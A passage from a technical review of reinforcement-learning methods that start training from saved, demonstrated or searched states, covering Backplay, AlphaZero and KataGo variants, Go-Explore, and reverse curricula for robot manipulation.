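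The other game, Pommerman, is much harder. Four players start in the corners of an 11-by-11 board and have to blow up wooden walls to get out. The last survivor wins. The learner played against three copies of the competition-winning program that had also supplied the recordings. In the sparse-reward version, the learner received a reward only at the end of a game of up to 800 steps, with +1 for a win and −1 for anything else.

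The order of starting states mattered a great deal here. Agents trained with Backplay on recordings of the winner soundly beat their opponents, whether they trained on four maps or 100. Agents that started from uniformly sampled states or from the ordinary start learned almost nothing. Backplay also did well with recordings of the runner-up, though less consistently. On about half of the 100 training maps, Backplay agents won more than 80 per cent of their games. Agents trained with DAgger, an imitation method in which the learner plays and the demonstrator supplies the right action for each state the learner reaches, won only about 20 per cent, roughly what the demonstrator would win against three copies of itself.

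Unlike the maze agents, the Pommerman agent could apply what it had learned to new maps, winning 416 of 1,000 games across ten of them. Its success rate ranged from 85 per cent on the easiest map to 18 per cent on the hardest, and on three maps it did little or no better than the demonstrator would have. The ten rates average 53 per cent, but 416 wins in 1,000 games is about 42 per cent, so either the harder maps had more of the games or one of the figures is wrong. The agent also learned to throw bombs, which the demonstrator never did.

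### When the order matters

In the mazes, a random recorded state is often close enough to the exit for a policy early in training to reach it by chance. With a 40-step recording, one attempt in ten starts within four steps of the exit. The maze also never changes, and an attempt can last 200 steps, which gives even a poor policy time to find the exit. As the policy improves, it begins to succeed from further away, so it learns easier starts before harder ones without anyone setting the order.

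In an 800-step Pommerman game, most random starting points leave the agent facing strong opponents for hundreds of steps. A beginner loses nearly all of these games, and the losses may teach it a harmful habit. Resnick and colleagues found that agents trained from the ordinary start learned not to use bombs. A novice who drops a bomb usually dies from it, but a player who never uses bombs cannot leave the starting corner. They don't report whether agents started at random points developed the same habit, but it would explain why those agents failed. An agent that starts near the end of a winner's game first learns that surviving is rewarded, and faces the dangerous opening only once it can play the rest of the game.

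Agents still needed a schedule when rewards were more frequent. Resnick and colleagues also trained agents with an extra 0.1 points for every item collected, and backplay still did much better than the other two methods. Montezuma's Revenge also has many rewards along the route, yet Salimans and Chen found the backward order vital to getting any benefit from their recording.

Sampling starting states from anywhere in the demonstration therefore seems to be enough when a novice agent can succeed from a fair share of them and failing from the others does little harm. The order of starting states matters much more when the agent must survive a long, dangerous stretch before it can match the demonstrator. This evidence is limited because it comes from three games, only one of which involved a human recording.

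### Starting board games in the middle

When a program learns a board game by playing itself, nearly every game has a winner, so rewards are common. Starting away from the opening solves other problems. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), learns entirely by playing itself. Its neural network estimates who will win from a position and which moves look promising, and a search through possible continuations uses those estimates to choose a move.

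Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, list three weaknesses of always beginning at the opening:

- The program varies its moves deliberately only in the first few turns, so it sees too few different positions from later in the game.
- The random moves that create variety also make it play worse, and it learns from that weaker play.
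- A whole game yields just one result, which has to serve as the lesson for every position in it.

An alternative, Go-Exploit, keeps an archive of positions from the program's own games or searches. It starts some games from the opening and the rest from random archived positions. In Go on a 9-by-9 board, the four versions of Go-Exploit scored 75 to 80 per cent against AlphaZero a third of the way through training and 64 to 67 per cent at the end. In Connect Four, they were about level with AlphaZero halfway through training and scored 59 to 64 per cent at the end.

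Most directly, Go-Exploit had more game results to learn from. Games that start in the middle are shorter, so it finished about twice as many as AlphaZero for the same amount of training data. It also visited more distinct late positions and predicted results better. In 9-by-9 Go, its average squared error ranged from 0.214 to 0.241, compared with 0.293 for AlphaZero. Trudeau and Bowling measured this on full games from the opening, the only kind AlphaZero trains on. Go-Exploit also had lower error when they took positions from the searches and played them out without random moves.

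Starting games from random archived positions helps less as the program improves. In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that Go-Exploit led AlphaZero early in training but lost its advantage later. Their explanation is that a weak program can learn from almost any position, while a strong one has already mastered most of them. They therefore restart from positions with high *regret*, which is the average squared difference between the program's estimate and the final result, taken over every move from that position to the end of the game. Half the games start from a small store of such positions, and a position becomes less likely to be chosen as the program learns to judge it correctly.

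Across 9-by-9 Go, Othello and Hex, this method averaged 77 Elo points more than AlphaZero, equivalent to scoring about 61 per cent against it. The clearest test started with a Go network that already won 69.3 per cent of its games against KataGo, a leading open-source program. After 40 more rounds of training with high-regret starts, the network won 78.2 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for AlphaZero's usual training and for Go-Exploit. Tsai and colleagues ran each experiment only twice, but the gap is well outside their margins of error.

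AlphaZero-style training can also use a reverse curriculum. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2023 method that starts self-play late in the game and gradually moves the start towards the opening. It sped up training mostly in the early phases, before the program had learned much about how games end.

### Human positions in KataGo

Go-Exploit can restart only from positions that its own play or search has produced. People study positions that a strong program may never produce, and KataGo's developers have trained it on such positions since 2019.

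KataGo's developers began with a single Go problem, number 120 in *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider it the hardest ever composed. Go programs trained in the usual way failed on it almost completely, because its strange shapes hardly ever occur in ordinary games. *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the trading firm Jane Street's blog, describes how the developers trained KataGo on this problem for one week, starting from its strongest network. About 12 per cent of the games started from the problem itself, and 58 per cent from later positions in human solutions and the program's own preferred lines. The other 30 per cent were ordinary games, to preserve KataGo's general skill.

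KataGo used the human positions only as starting points. Its developers gave it no human moves to copy or human judgements of who was ahead. The number of possible lines grows exponentially with the number of moves, so choosing evenly among all the positions would have started nearly every game close to its end. The developers therefore made later positions less likely to be chosen, so that each move number came up about equally often. A single recording doesn't have this problem, because it contains one state per time step.

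KataGo confirmed most of the surprising tactics people had found. It rediscovered one of them, an odd-looking move called the guzumi, only in the last few days of the week. It also proposed new moves in the main line, which changed the expected result from a Black win by three points to a White win by one or two. The experiment had no control, and the post leaves open whether KataGo would have done as well starting only from the original problem.

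*KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120*, by Friday9i, describes a later project that trained a program for 11 months on two consumer graphics cards. Thomas Redecker, an expert on the problem, looked for positions that each new version handled badly. Friday9i then had the program play from those positions until it handled them well, and Redecker looked for new weaknesses. This resembles the regret method, but with a human expert finding the program's mistakes.

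KataGo's general training has used external positions more sparingly. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, a set of release notes, describes networks for which 5 to 10 per cent of the training data came from human games and other outside sources, either as starting positions or as positions with a suggested move to search more deeply. One aim was to improve play in a complicated corner opening known as the flying dagger. According to the notes, these networks might be slightly weaker in games against other versions of KataGo, perhaps because they had to learn shapes that seldom arise in those games. Later networks in the same run were much stronger, but KataGo's developers credit the large gains to reductions in the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update. They now write in KataGo's documentation that the program doesn't need external data to reach the top level, but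 that the data helps a little against some opponents and noticeably when people use the program to analyse their own games.

Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have also used chosen positions to repair a weakness. Researchers had trained an opponent that regularly beat KataGo by steering it into a type of position it misjudged. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (first published in 2022), a paper on that attack, reports that KataGo's creator, David Wu, spent hours adding examples by hand, including groups of stones that differed only in the details that mattered. At first, only 0.08 per cent of self-play games began from such positions, rising later to a few tenths of a per cent. Over six months, the original attack became much less successful.

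The repair didn't carry over well to similar positions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new opponents that beat the repaired networks, mostly with variants of the same attack that a human player would hardly tell apart. Evidently, a few well-chosen starting positions can correct a mistake that persisted through millions of ordinary games, but the correction may not extend far beyond those positions.

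Chosen positions can cover more of the game on a small board. KataGo's *Extra Networks* lists a 9-by-9 network from 2023 that trained for months on a diverse set of positions, including large trees of positions that the main networks had misjudged. The developers think it is still among their strongest for that board size.

### Pokémon, and Atari today

Recent work on Pokémon Red, a long role-playing game for the Game Boy, uses saved states more simply, to start the agent at a point that can make the game easier. In *Pokemon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent works towards goals covering about 20 per cent of the game. It starts with the water creature Squirtle already chosen, because Squirtle has an advantage against the first major opponent.

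Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026), in *PokeRL*, divide the game's opening into three tasks and start each from its own saved state. The agent leaves the house in about 65 per cent of attempts, reaches the tall grass in about 60 per cent, and wins the first battle in about half. They trained an agent separately on each task and left joining the tasks into one continuous game to future work. If the agents could play in sequence at these rates, they would complete all three tasks about one time in five. A reverse curriculum would instead have trained a single policy, beginning with the battle. They report no comparison with training from the start of the game, so it is unclear how much the saved states helped. They also used frequent, hand-designed rewards, which reduce the need for resets.

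In Atari games, too, some of the newer evidence comes from states that the agents reached themselves. Tsai and colleagues applied high-regret restarts to MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. In a preliminary test on Pac-Man, the score rose from 3,704 to 5,166 with the same amount of training. On Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore has since beaten Salimans and Chen's record of 74,500 points with archive restarts.

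## What changes when search, and not a person, finds the states to restart from?

A human recording gives the learner a route that already reaches the reward. Go-Explore has to find its own route, and its original version does so by pressing buttons at random, without a neural network. It still got much further than methods that explore in more elaborate ways. Ecoffet and colleagues think those methods have two faults that returning to stored states fixes.

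### Losing track and failing to get back

Before Go-Explore, the usual remedy for sparse rewards was *intrinsic motivation*, which gives the learner a bonus for reaching states it has seldom seen. The bonus for a state shrinks with every visit. *Go-Explore* gives the example of an agent that starts between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, strays into the east maze by chance, and explores all of that. The unexplored half of the west maze still offers bonuses, but the agent has used up those along the route to it, and its network has probably forgotten the route. Ecoffet and colleagues call this *detachment*, which means losing track of a promising area before fully exploring it.

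*Derailment* happens when a learner tries to return to a promising state but its exploration prevents it from getting there. Most agents explore by mixing in random actions throughout. Suppose, for illustration, that a state takes 100 precise actions to reach and the agent acts at random 5 per cent of the time. It would get there without a random action in only about 0.6 per cent of attempts. With less randomness it would return more often, but it would hardly explore once it arrived.

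Detachment is mainly a hypothesis, but there is some direct evidence for derailment. Ecoffet and colleagues gave a simulated robot arm a bonus for reaching new states and examined 20 training runs. The arm closed its gripper around an object in every run, but in 18 of them it did this at most a tenth as often as it merely touched the object, even though closed-grip states carried some of the largest bonuses. The policy had found the grip but couldn't reliably repeat it.

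### An archive of cells

A video game has too many distinct states to store, so Go-Explore groups similar ones into *cells* and keeps one state for each. In the simplest version, the program converts the screen to greyscale, shrinks it to 11 by 8 pixels, and limits it to eight shades. Screens that then look identical belong to the same cell. A small movement often keeps the game in the same cell, but walking across the room takes it to a different one.

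The search then repeats five steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, favouring those it has seldom visited.
2. Return to that cell by loading its saved game state.
3. Take 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95 per cent of the time so that the character keeps moving in one direction for a while.
4. Store every new cell, along with the saved state, the score and the full list of actions that led there.
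5. If the search has reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, replace the stored version.

In the 2020 version, the chance of choosing a cell is usually proportional to 1/√(C + 1), where C is the number of times exploration has visited it. A cell with 3 visits is therefore five times as likely to be chosen as one with 99. A cell's chance never falls to zero, so exploration can always restart from it.

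On the cliff walk, this kind of search saves about as many attempts as a recording does. If it always restarted from the furthest state it had reached, it would advance one state per attempt on average and cross 20 states in about 20 attempts instead of a million. Unlike Backplay, which works backwards from a known success, search with an archive works forwards and doesn't require the goal's location.

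What the search finds depends heavily on how its designers define a cell. In Pitfall, a jungle game with 255 rooms, many situations look almost identical but require different actions. Using shrunken screens as cells, the original search reached about 22 rooms and found no reward. With 16 shades instead of eight, it reached as many as 30 rooms before it ran out of memory. When the designers defined cells by room number and position on the screen, the search visited all 255 rooms. In Montezuma's Revenge, they added the level and the keys the character was holding, and the search finished the first level after an average of 58 million frames. With shrunken screens it took 640 million, counting only the 57 per cent of runs that finished the level.

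### From a list of button presses to a policy

The search produces a list of actions that works only if the game behaves exactly the same way every time. A second phase, *robustification*, turns it into a policy that can handle noise. Salimans and Chen's backward algorithm trains a network from the search's best trajectories, which take the place of human demonstrations. The noise in this phase comes from a forced wait of up to 30 steps at the start and from *sticky actions*, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the player chose.

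With a single demonstration, only 40 per cent of robustification attempts succeeded. The designers then adapted the algorithm to use ten demonstrations from ten separate searches, starting each episode from a point in one of them at random, and all five attempts with this version succeeded.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the agent learns more by combining ten routes, because an attempt counts as a success once the agent can match any one of its demonstrations from the beginning of the game. If each route had an independent 40 per cent chance of working, at least one of the ten would work 99.4 per cent of the time. Either way, a search can easily supply ten routes. A run that finished the first level took about 11 hours on one machine to do so. Salimans and Chen designed their algorithm for a single recording because human demonstrations are expensive.

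Robustification took about 4.4 billion frames, compared with 1.2 billion for the search. For their 2020 results, Ecoffet and colleagues also started some episodes from the game's ordinary beginning and trained the network partly to imitate the recorded actions, so those scores can't be credited to resets alone. This version produced working policies for Gravitar and Pitfall, the two games on which Salimans and Chen's method had failed with human recordings.

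### What the search achieved

The table shows average scores in the two best-known games. All the Go-Explore figures come from tests with sticky actions.

| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Best earlier algorithm without demonstrations | 11,618 | 0 |
| Go-Explore 2019, shrunken screens | 43,763 | no reward found |
| Go-Explore 2019, cells based on game knowledge | 666,474 | 59,494 |
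| Go-Explore 2020, shrunken screens | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore 2020, cells based on game knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore 2020, game knowledge, returns by learned policy | 97,728 | 20,093 |

In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues made it possible to explore Pitfall with shrunken screens by automating the shrinking. Their program regularly tries different image sizes and numbers of shades on recent frames and picks a combination that spreads the frames evenly over a reasonable number of cells.

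Without game knowledge, Go-Explore scored lower on Montezuma's Revenge than the best score of Salimans and Chen's agent. But that agent's score fell sharply when the test randomly repeated its actions, so Go-Explore's policies were probably more reliable.

In the 2019 result with game knowledge, the demonstrations from the search scored between 35,200 and 51,900, well below the human recording's 71,500. However, all of them finished the third level, and the human recording did not. Later levels are nearly identical to the third, so a policy that can finish it can keep going. The trained policies completed about 50 levels on average, and the best run scored 18 million points, compared with a human record of 1.2 million. A demonstration's score is evidently a poor guide to its value as a source of start states, since the higher-scoring human player never reached the states that mattered most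 for the rest of the game.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of using human rather than machine demonstrations, because the search supplied ten routes and the person only one, and the learners also trained under different conditions.

Ecoffet and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The arm received a reward only when the object was on the right shelf. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, found no reward in a billion frames of training, and adding a bonus for new states didn't help even after two billion. Go-Explore found a solution in all 200 runs, each with only 20 million frames of search, and robustification then produced a reliable policy in 198 of them. The cells again contained human knowledge, such as whether the gripper was touching or holding the object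 and how far the door was open. The solutions varied widely, from putting the object down gently to throwing it onto the shelf.

### The argument about saved games

Uber AI Labs announced Go-Explore's scores in 2018, before the paper came out, and critics objected that the search had solved an easier problem. It trained in a game that never varied and could jump back to any earlier moment, while most of the methods in the comparison had to start from the beginning and cope with noise throughout training. Researchers chose Montezuma's Revenge as a test because they wanted exploration methods that would also work elsewhere, and many environments have no saved states. The first scores also came from an easier test, which had a random wait at the start but no sticky actions.

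*Go-Explore* corrected the test by adding sticky actions. In response to the main objection, it distinguishes tasks that are unpredictable only when the finished policy is in use from tasks that are also unpredictable during training. Robots, for example, mostly train in simulators, because training a real one is slow and can damage it. If the simulator can save its state and repeat events exactly, training should take advantage of that. The paper limits its claims to tasks of this kind.

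That is a fair answer wherever a good simulator exists, but it doesn't make the comparison with the earlier algorithms equal. Adding noise afterwards may also leave one problem unsolved. *Go-Explore* gives the example of a robot that has to cross a busy highway, with a bridge some distance away. Suppose the highway has ten lanes and the robot survives each with probability one half, whatever it does. It would cross in one go about once in 1,024 attempts, but a search that saves its progress after every lane needs only about 20 tries, two per lane. Because the archive keeps shorter routes over longer ones, it then stores the route through the traffic, which no amount of training can make safe, and discards the one over the bridge.

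An archive therefore keeps routes that succeeded by luck as well as reliable ones. The designers suggest running the search many times to see which routes work consistently, or giving the second phase more routes to learn from. It is unknown how often the problem occurs in practice, but it did not prevent robustification in these experiments.

A more thorough solution is to make the agent travel back to each cell by its own actions. Ecoffet and colleagues trained a policy to do this in a noisy game without loading any saved states. The agent follows the stored route cell by cell, with a small reward for each cell it reaches, and starts exploring when it arrives. If it gets stuck on the way, its actions gradually become more random. An unreliable shortcut is much less likely to survive, because the agent has to repeat it every time it returns. When the agent also used the policy to head for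 new goals after returning, it discovered about four times as many cells as it did with random actions.

In both games, this version scored far above earlier algorithms tested with sticky actions, so the archive is valuable even without saved states. But it scored far below the version that loads them, which suggests that a large part of the record scores depended on the simulator. Ecoffet and colleagues tested the travelling version only with game knowledge in the cells, so their results don't show what the method can do with neither saved states nor game knowledge.

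Agent57, a DeepMind system from the same year, shows that detachment may slow down methods that use novelty bonuses but doesn't always prevent them from succeeding. It exceeded average human scores on all 57 games in the standard Atari set without restoring states, although it needed 100 billion frames and was tested without sticky actions. It scored 18,756 on Pitfall, more than Go-Explore managed with shrunken screens, but only 9,352 on Montezuma's Revenge.

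### Better ways to choose where to restart

Visit counts don't show the shape of the area the search has covered. *TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) adds one term to Go-Explore's formula for choosing cells. The program looks for holes in the archive, which are unvisited regions completely surrounded by visited cells. A hole might be a room whose door the agent has not found, or solid wall. The cells around it share a bonus that grows with the size of the hole. Each time the search tries to enter from one of these cells, that cell's share shrinks, and after a set number of tries the cell gets no bonus. Once no cell around the hole gets a bonus, the program treats the region as sealed.

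On 189 test worlds with enclosed rooms, mazes and bottlenecks, TopoExplore found the goal in 167 and plain Go-Explore in 152. In the worlds where both succeeded, TopoExplore took a median of 126,000 steps and Go-Explore 186,000. TopoExplore's extra term made no clear difference to the score on Montezuma's Revenge. The search surrounded a room before entering it in only 7 of 100 runs, so there was seldom a hole in the explored area to investigate.

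*Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) uses a language model, GPT-4, to direct the search. GPT-4 reads descriptions of the stored states, picks the most promising one, chooses actions from there, and decides which new states are interesting enough to keep. In one task, an agent in a grid world had to put one object next to another within 250 steps. The full system succeeded in 84 per cent of 25 runs. Success fell to 64 per cent when the system kept every state, to 48 per cent when it picked restart states at random, and to 24 per cent when it took random actions. A version of the original Go-Explore succeeded in 4 per cent, though 250 steps is far fewer than the millions or billions that method normally uses.

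In a text-based cooking game, making Intelligent Go-Explore act at random reduced its success rate from 92 per cent to zero, while making it pick restart states at random reduced the rate only to 76 per cent. A well-chosen restart state helps little if the agent can't choose useful actions from there. Random actions were enough for Go-Explore on Atari because the emulator could run an enormous number of attempts. Intelligent Go-Explore still loads saved states in these experiments, and it searches for solutions without training a policy on them.

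A language model can also restart from points in its own reasoning. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (Zheng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) adapts Go-Explore to mathematics problems in a method called FR3E. The model first writes a solution. The program then finds the tokens where the model was least certain what to write next, measured by the entropy of its next-token probabilities. It cuts the solution at these points and has the model finish it several times from each one. The share of correct endings estimates how good each partial solution is, which the usual method of scoring only whole answers can't do.

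With a 32-billion-parameter model, FR3E scored 40.2 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 34.1 per cent for a similar method that always starts from the problem. A smaller general model gained 2.5 percentage points, and a model already specialised in mathematics gained nothing. The AIME has 30 problems, so even the largest gain is fewer than two problems. Zheng and colleagues also could not give both methods equal computation.

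FR3E drops a problem from the current batch if all of the model's attempts fail. Go-Explore can store progress long before it finds any reward because it counts reaching a new room as progress, but FR3E has no similar measure for a mathematical argument. FR3E therefore can't learn from problems the model never solves. Qu and colleagues use prefixes written by people for these problems.

### What a person's states contain

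Most states in a human recording lead toward the goal, whereas a search archive treats a dead end as just as worth storing as a corridor to the exit until its visit counts show otherwise. An ordinary human route also tolerates some error, because people press buttons slightly early or late. For example, a person asked to cross the highway would take the bridge. Salimans and Chen's recording has less of this tolerance than most because its mistakes were edited out.

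Search isn't limited by a player's skill or patience, so it can keep improving the routes in its archive. The archive also contains many states off the best route, including some that a competent player would never enter. These could help a learner that strays from the route, because a single recording offers no practice there.

A direct route also leaves out the search needed to find it. Carlson compared two sets of training data for a model that looks for objects in simulated homes. One set contained the shortest paths to the objects, computed by a planner that knew where they were. The other contained the paths taken by a version of TopoExplore that had to search for them. The model learned by imitation, without resets. In unfamiliar homes, it succeeded 11 per cent of the time after training on the shortest paths and 18 per cent after training on the searches. The shortest paths went straight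 to objects that were not yet in view, so they contained no examples of how to look for one. There was no clear difference on new kinds of object.

The search still relies on human judgement after the human player is replaced. In Pitfall, the original Go-Explore found no reward until its designers specified rooms and positions as the features that mattered. Lu and colleagues use a language model instead of handwritten rules, but they describe the model as a source of human ideas about what is interesting, learned from its training text.

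## How do robots learn from demonstration states and reverse curricula?

Go-Explore searches forwards from the ordinary start because the reward's location is unknown. The designer of a robot task usually knows what the finished task looks like, so the search for start states can begin there. Florensa and colleagues showed in 2017 that a learner can learn such tasks from one finished state, without a demonstration.

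### Working outwards from the goal

They trained a simulated seven-joint arm on two fiddly tasks. In one, the arm had to push a ring down a tight-fitting peg. In the other, it had to put a key into a keyhole, turn it a quarter-turn clockwise, push it forward and turn it back. The only reward came on completion. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Pick a state from the current list of start states, which at first holds only the finished task. Take 50 random actions from there and store every state along the way. Repeat until the list holds 10,000 states.
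2. Train the policy from 200 of these states, chosen at random, and from 100 useful start states from earlier rounds, so that it doesn't forget what it has learned.
3. Use the results of those attempts to estimate how often the policy succeeds from each state.
4. Keep the states with a success rate between 10 and 90 per cent as the list for the next round.

The arm moves away from the goal by taking random actions, so every state it reaches is physically possible. Randomly changing its joint angles instead could leave the hand inside a solid object.

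The finished policy had to succeed from anywhere within 40 centimetres of the goal. With ordinary training, it succeeded only from easy starts, such as those with the ring already on the peg. These made up about 10 per cent of starts in the ring task and 2 per cent in the key task. With the reverse curriculum, the policy also learned to succeed from a wide range of distant starts. A version that skipped the fourth step and expanded from every state also beat ordinary training but learned more slowly than the full method.

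The method needs a task that random actions can undo, such as putting a ring on a peg, and those actions must also redo it reasonably often. In *Automatic Curricula via Expert Demonstrations*, Dai, Hofmann and Williams (2021) tried the method on a simulated arm stacking two blocks. After 400 million steps, the start states still hadn't spread to the task's ordinary ones, and the policy never succeeded in tests. This is probably because random actions easily knock a block off a stack but almost never pick it up again. *Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control* (2019) raises the same objection to random walks and instead takes its start states from a demonstration, working backwards.

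### What the resets contribute

A recording of someone picking up a block contains the states that random walks miss. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, recorded 100 demonstrations in virtual reality of a simulated arm stacking up to six blocks. They used the recordings in three ways:

- The agent trained on the recorded moves alongside its own experience.
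- An imitation term pulled the policy towards the demonstrator's action, but only where the agent's own value estimates rated that action above the one it would have chosen.
- In one version, some episodes started from a random state in a random demonstration, with that demonstration's final layout as the goal.

They trained the agent with and without the resets, which isolates their effect. The table gives success rates from ordinary starts.

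| Blocks in the stack | Reward | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Finished stack only | 99% | 97% |
| 3 | Finished stack only | 99% | 89% |
| 4 | Finished stack only | 1% | 54% |
| 4 | Each block in place | 91% | 73% |
| 5 | Each block in place | 49% | 50% |
| 6 | Each block in place | 4% | 32% |

The resets helped most on the hardest tasks and did some harm on the easier ones. According to Nair and colleagues, an agent building a tall stack learns to stop early because adding another block might knock over the tower, so stopping can bring more reward. Regularly starting from a taller tower lets the agent learn how much reward it gets for finishing. On short stacks, the agent has less reason to stop early, and the resets bias training towards late states and make its value estimates too high.

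These figures are medians over very few runs, with two runs per version for four and five blocks and one for six. The resets alone weren't enough, because the agent never completed the longer stacks without the imitation term.

*DeepMimic* (2018) describes a similar trap in learning a backflip. The learner controls a simulated human body and earns reward at each moment for matching the pose in a short motion-capture clip. Until it can land, jumping earns less reward than staying on the ground, so training discourages jumping. *DeepMimic* avoids this by starting each episode at a random moment in the clip, a method called *reference state initialization*. Some episodes start in mid-air, letting the learner practise landing before it can jump.

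In tests that always began from the same fixed state, the backflip scored 0.791 out of 1 when trained with reference-state starts and 0.730 without them. The sideflip improved from 0.717 to 0.823 with them, while a spinning kick and a walk scored almost the same either way. The backflip policy trained without reference states never turned over in the air. It made a small backwards hop and stayed upright, which apparently matched enough of the clip to earn most of the reward, so its score was only slightly lower. Most of the scores come from a single run, though *DeepMimic* reports that the behaviour was consistent across several.

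In *DeepMimic*, the resets again worked together with another component, a rule that ends an episode when the character falls so that the learner doesn't spend its time struggling on the floor. Without that rule, the backflip scored only 0.379, even with resets to reference states.

### Several recordings for varied layouts

An Atari game always starts on the same screen, so training is complete once the policy can succeed from the beginning of one recording. A robot has to handle objects that are in different places each time. Dai and colleagues tested a curriculum modelled on Salimans and Chen's on their two-block stacking task, using one demonstration. The agent worked back to the start of the recording fairly quickly, but when training switched to random layouts, its success rate dropped to zero and never recovered.

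ACED can use any number of demonstrations. It cuts each one into the same number of sections and starts episodes from the last section of a randomly chosen demonstration. When the average score over recent episodes passes a threshold, it moves back one section. After the first section, it switches to ordinary starts. The demonstrations came from a hand-written program, not a person.

On a simpler task, moving one block to a target, ACED without imitation succeeded in 93 to 100 per cent of tests, depending on the number of demonstrations. With a single demonstration, it succeeded in 97 per cent of tests, compared with 4 per cent for behaviour cloning from the same demonstration. For stacking, Dai and colleagues first trained the policy by imitation and then used ACED. With 20 demonstrations, this succeeded in 96 to 100 per cent of tests, although the imitation stage alone had a success rate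 of zero. The comparison with the single-demonstration curriculum is uneven because ACED had more demonstrations and an imitation stage.

More demonstrations didn't always make learning faster. With 100 demonstrations, the arm copied the demonstrator's order in all ten stacking runs, placing the lower block at the target and then the upper one on top. With 20, it found a shorter method in all ten runs, stacking the blocks where they lay and carrying both to the target together. The runs with 20 demonstrations needed 120 to 143 million steps, compared with 170 to 213 million with 100.

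Recordings of the same task can differ in length and approach, so a single schedule for moving the starting point back may not suit them all. In *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demo Efficiency*, Tao, Shukla and colleagues (2024) give each demonstration its own starting point, which moves back when the agent has succeeded from it several times in a row. The program more often picks demonstrations for which the agent has made the least progress. It also shortens the time limit for attempts that begin near the goal, so that failed attempts there end quickly.

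Once every starting point has moved back to the beginning of its demonstration, the agent can solve the task only from layouts close to the recorded ones. A *forward curriculum* then trains it on ordinary random layouts, favouring those it can almost solve. In 21 simulated tasks, the two-stage method was the only one tested that solved every main task from five demonstrations or fewer. During the first stage, half of each training batch came from the recordings, so the agent also learned from the demonstrators' actions.

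*DemoStart* (Bauza, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does not use the recorded actions. It trains a simulated arm with a three-fingered hand, which is hard for a person to operate directly. The demonstrator used simpler controls, so the recorded actions would have been useless to the learner, but the recorded states were still valid.

DemoStart draws one ordinary start and eight states from a demonstration, one from each eighth of the recording, and tries them in order from hardest to easiest. The policy makes four test attempts from each state. If all four fail, the program moves to the next, easier state. If some succeed and some fail, it trains on 50 attempts from that state. If all four succeed, it draws a new set. A state with a 50 per cent success rate gives mixed results 88 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for a state with a 1 per cent success rate. As the policy improves,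 training moves towards ordinary starts without a fixed schedule.

Trying the hardest states first also limits the influence of clumsy recordings. If the demonstrator held an object badly, an agent that keeps starting from that moment may learn to correct a bad grip instead of taking a good one. Once the agent can grasp the object on its own, DemoStart stops training it from states where the object is already in the hand.

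Bauza and colleagues used between 2 and 60 demonstrations per task and reached success rates above 98 per cent in simulation on every task, including threading a nut onto a bolt. They also tried ordinary training with the same sparse reward on two plug tasks, and it never solved either. The demonstrations did not each have to show the whole task. For plug insertion, 12 began with the plug upright and 8 showed only how to turn it upright, so the agent had to combine the two stages itself.

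### A worked example from 2026

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoDemo*, adapted Tao and colleagues' reverse curriculum to run in 2,048 copies of a simulator at once. They started from 20 demonstrations per task, which a person had recorded by steering a real arm with a virtual-reality controller. These recordings contained no simulator states to load, so Park and colleagues estimated the objects' positions from a depth camera, replayed the arm's movements in simulation, and kept the replays that succeeded.

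Suppose one demonstration lasts 16 seconds, or 320 steps, and its starting point is now at step 304. The rule works as follows:

1. Among the attempts that use this demonstration, about half start exactly at step 304, a quarter at step 305, an eighth at step 306, and so on.
2. The program counts only the attempts that started exactly at step 304.
3. When at least ten of these have finished, and nine of the latest ten succeeded, the starting point moves back 16 steps to step 288.
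4. After 18 more moves, the starting point reaches the beginning. The demonstration counts as solved when the agent passes the same test there.
5. When the agent has solved 10 of the 20 demonstrations, all training switches to ordinary random layouts.

A policy with a true success rate of 50 per cent has about a 1 per cent chance of passing a given set of ten attempts, compared with 38 per cent for a policy with a true success rate of 80 per cent. The last step prevents a few difficult recordings from delaying the rest.

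Tao and colleagues' original rule required three successes in a row in the one copy of the simulator assigned to each demonstration. The rule doesn't scale to many copies per demonstration, because they would all have to meet the condition at the same time. If 100 copies shared a demonstration and each attempt succeeded 95 per cent of the time, all 100 would have three straight successes only about once in five million tries. On an early version of one task, the reverse stage took 8.2 hours under the original rule. Pooling all attempts from each starting point reduced this to 29 minutes but used more simulated steps.

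DiscoDemo is designed to produce varied training data for another robot policy, so it adds a reward for succeeding in different ways. Half of each training batch comes from the recordings, as in Tao and colleagues' method.

### Start states without a recording

The other 2026 method, OmniReset, has no demonstrations and no schedule. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, have a program construct four kinds of start state:

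- The object lies somewhere on the table and the gripper is somewhere else in the workspace.
- The object lies on the table and the gripper is next to it, open or closed.
- The gripper is already holding the object in the air.
- The object is at or near its goal, for example with a peg partly in its hole, and the gripper is close to it.

The program makes the last kind by putting the object in its final position and dislodging it with small random forces. This resembles Florensa and colleagues' random walks, but the program also generates grasps directly, so the learner doesn't depend on random actions to pick anything up. Training draws evenly from all four sets. The learner still worked backwards, succeeding first near the goal and later from the table, as agents with unscheduled starts did in Resnick and colleagues' mazes. It needed many parallel simulators to succeed from the table. With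 fewer, it made progress only from the later states.

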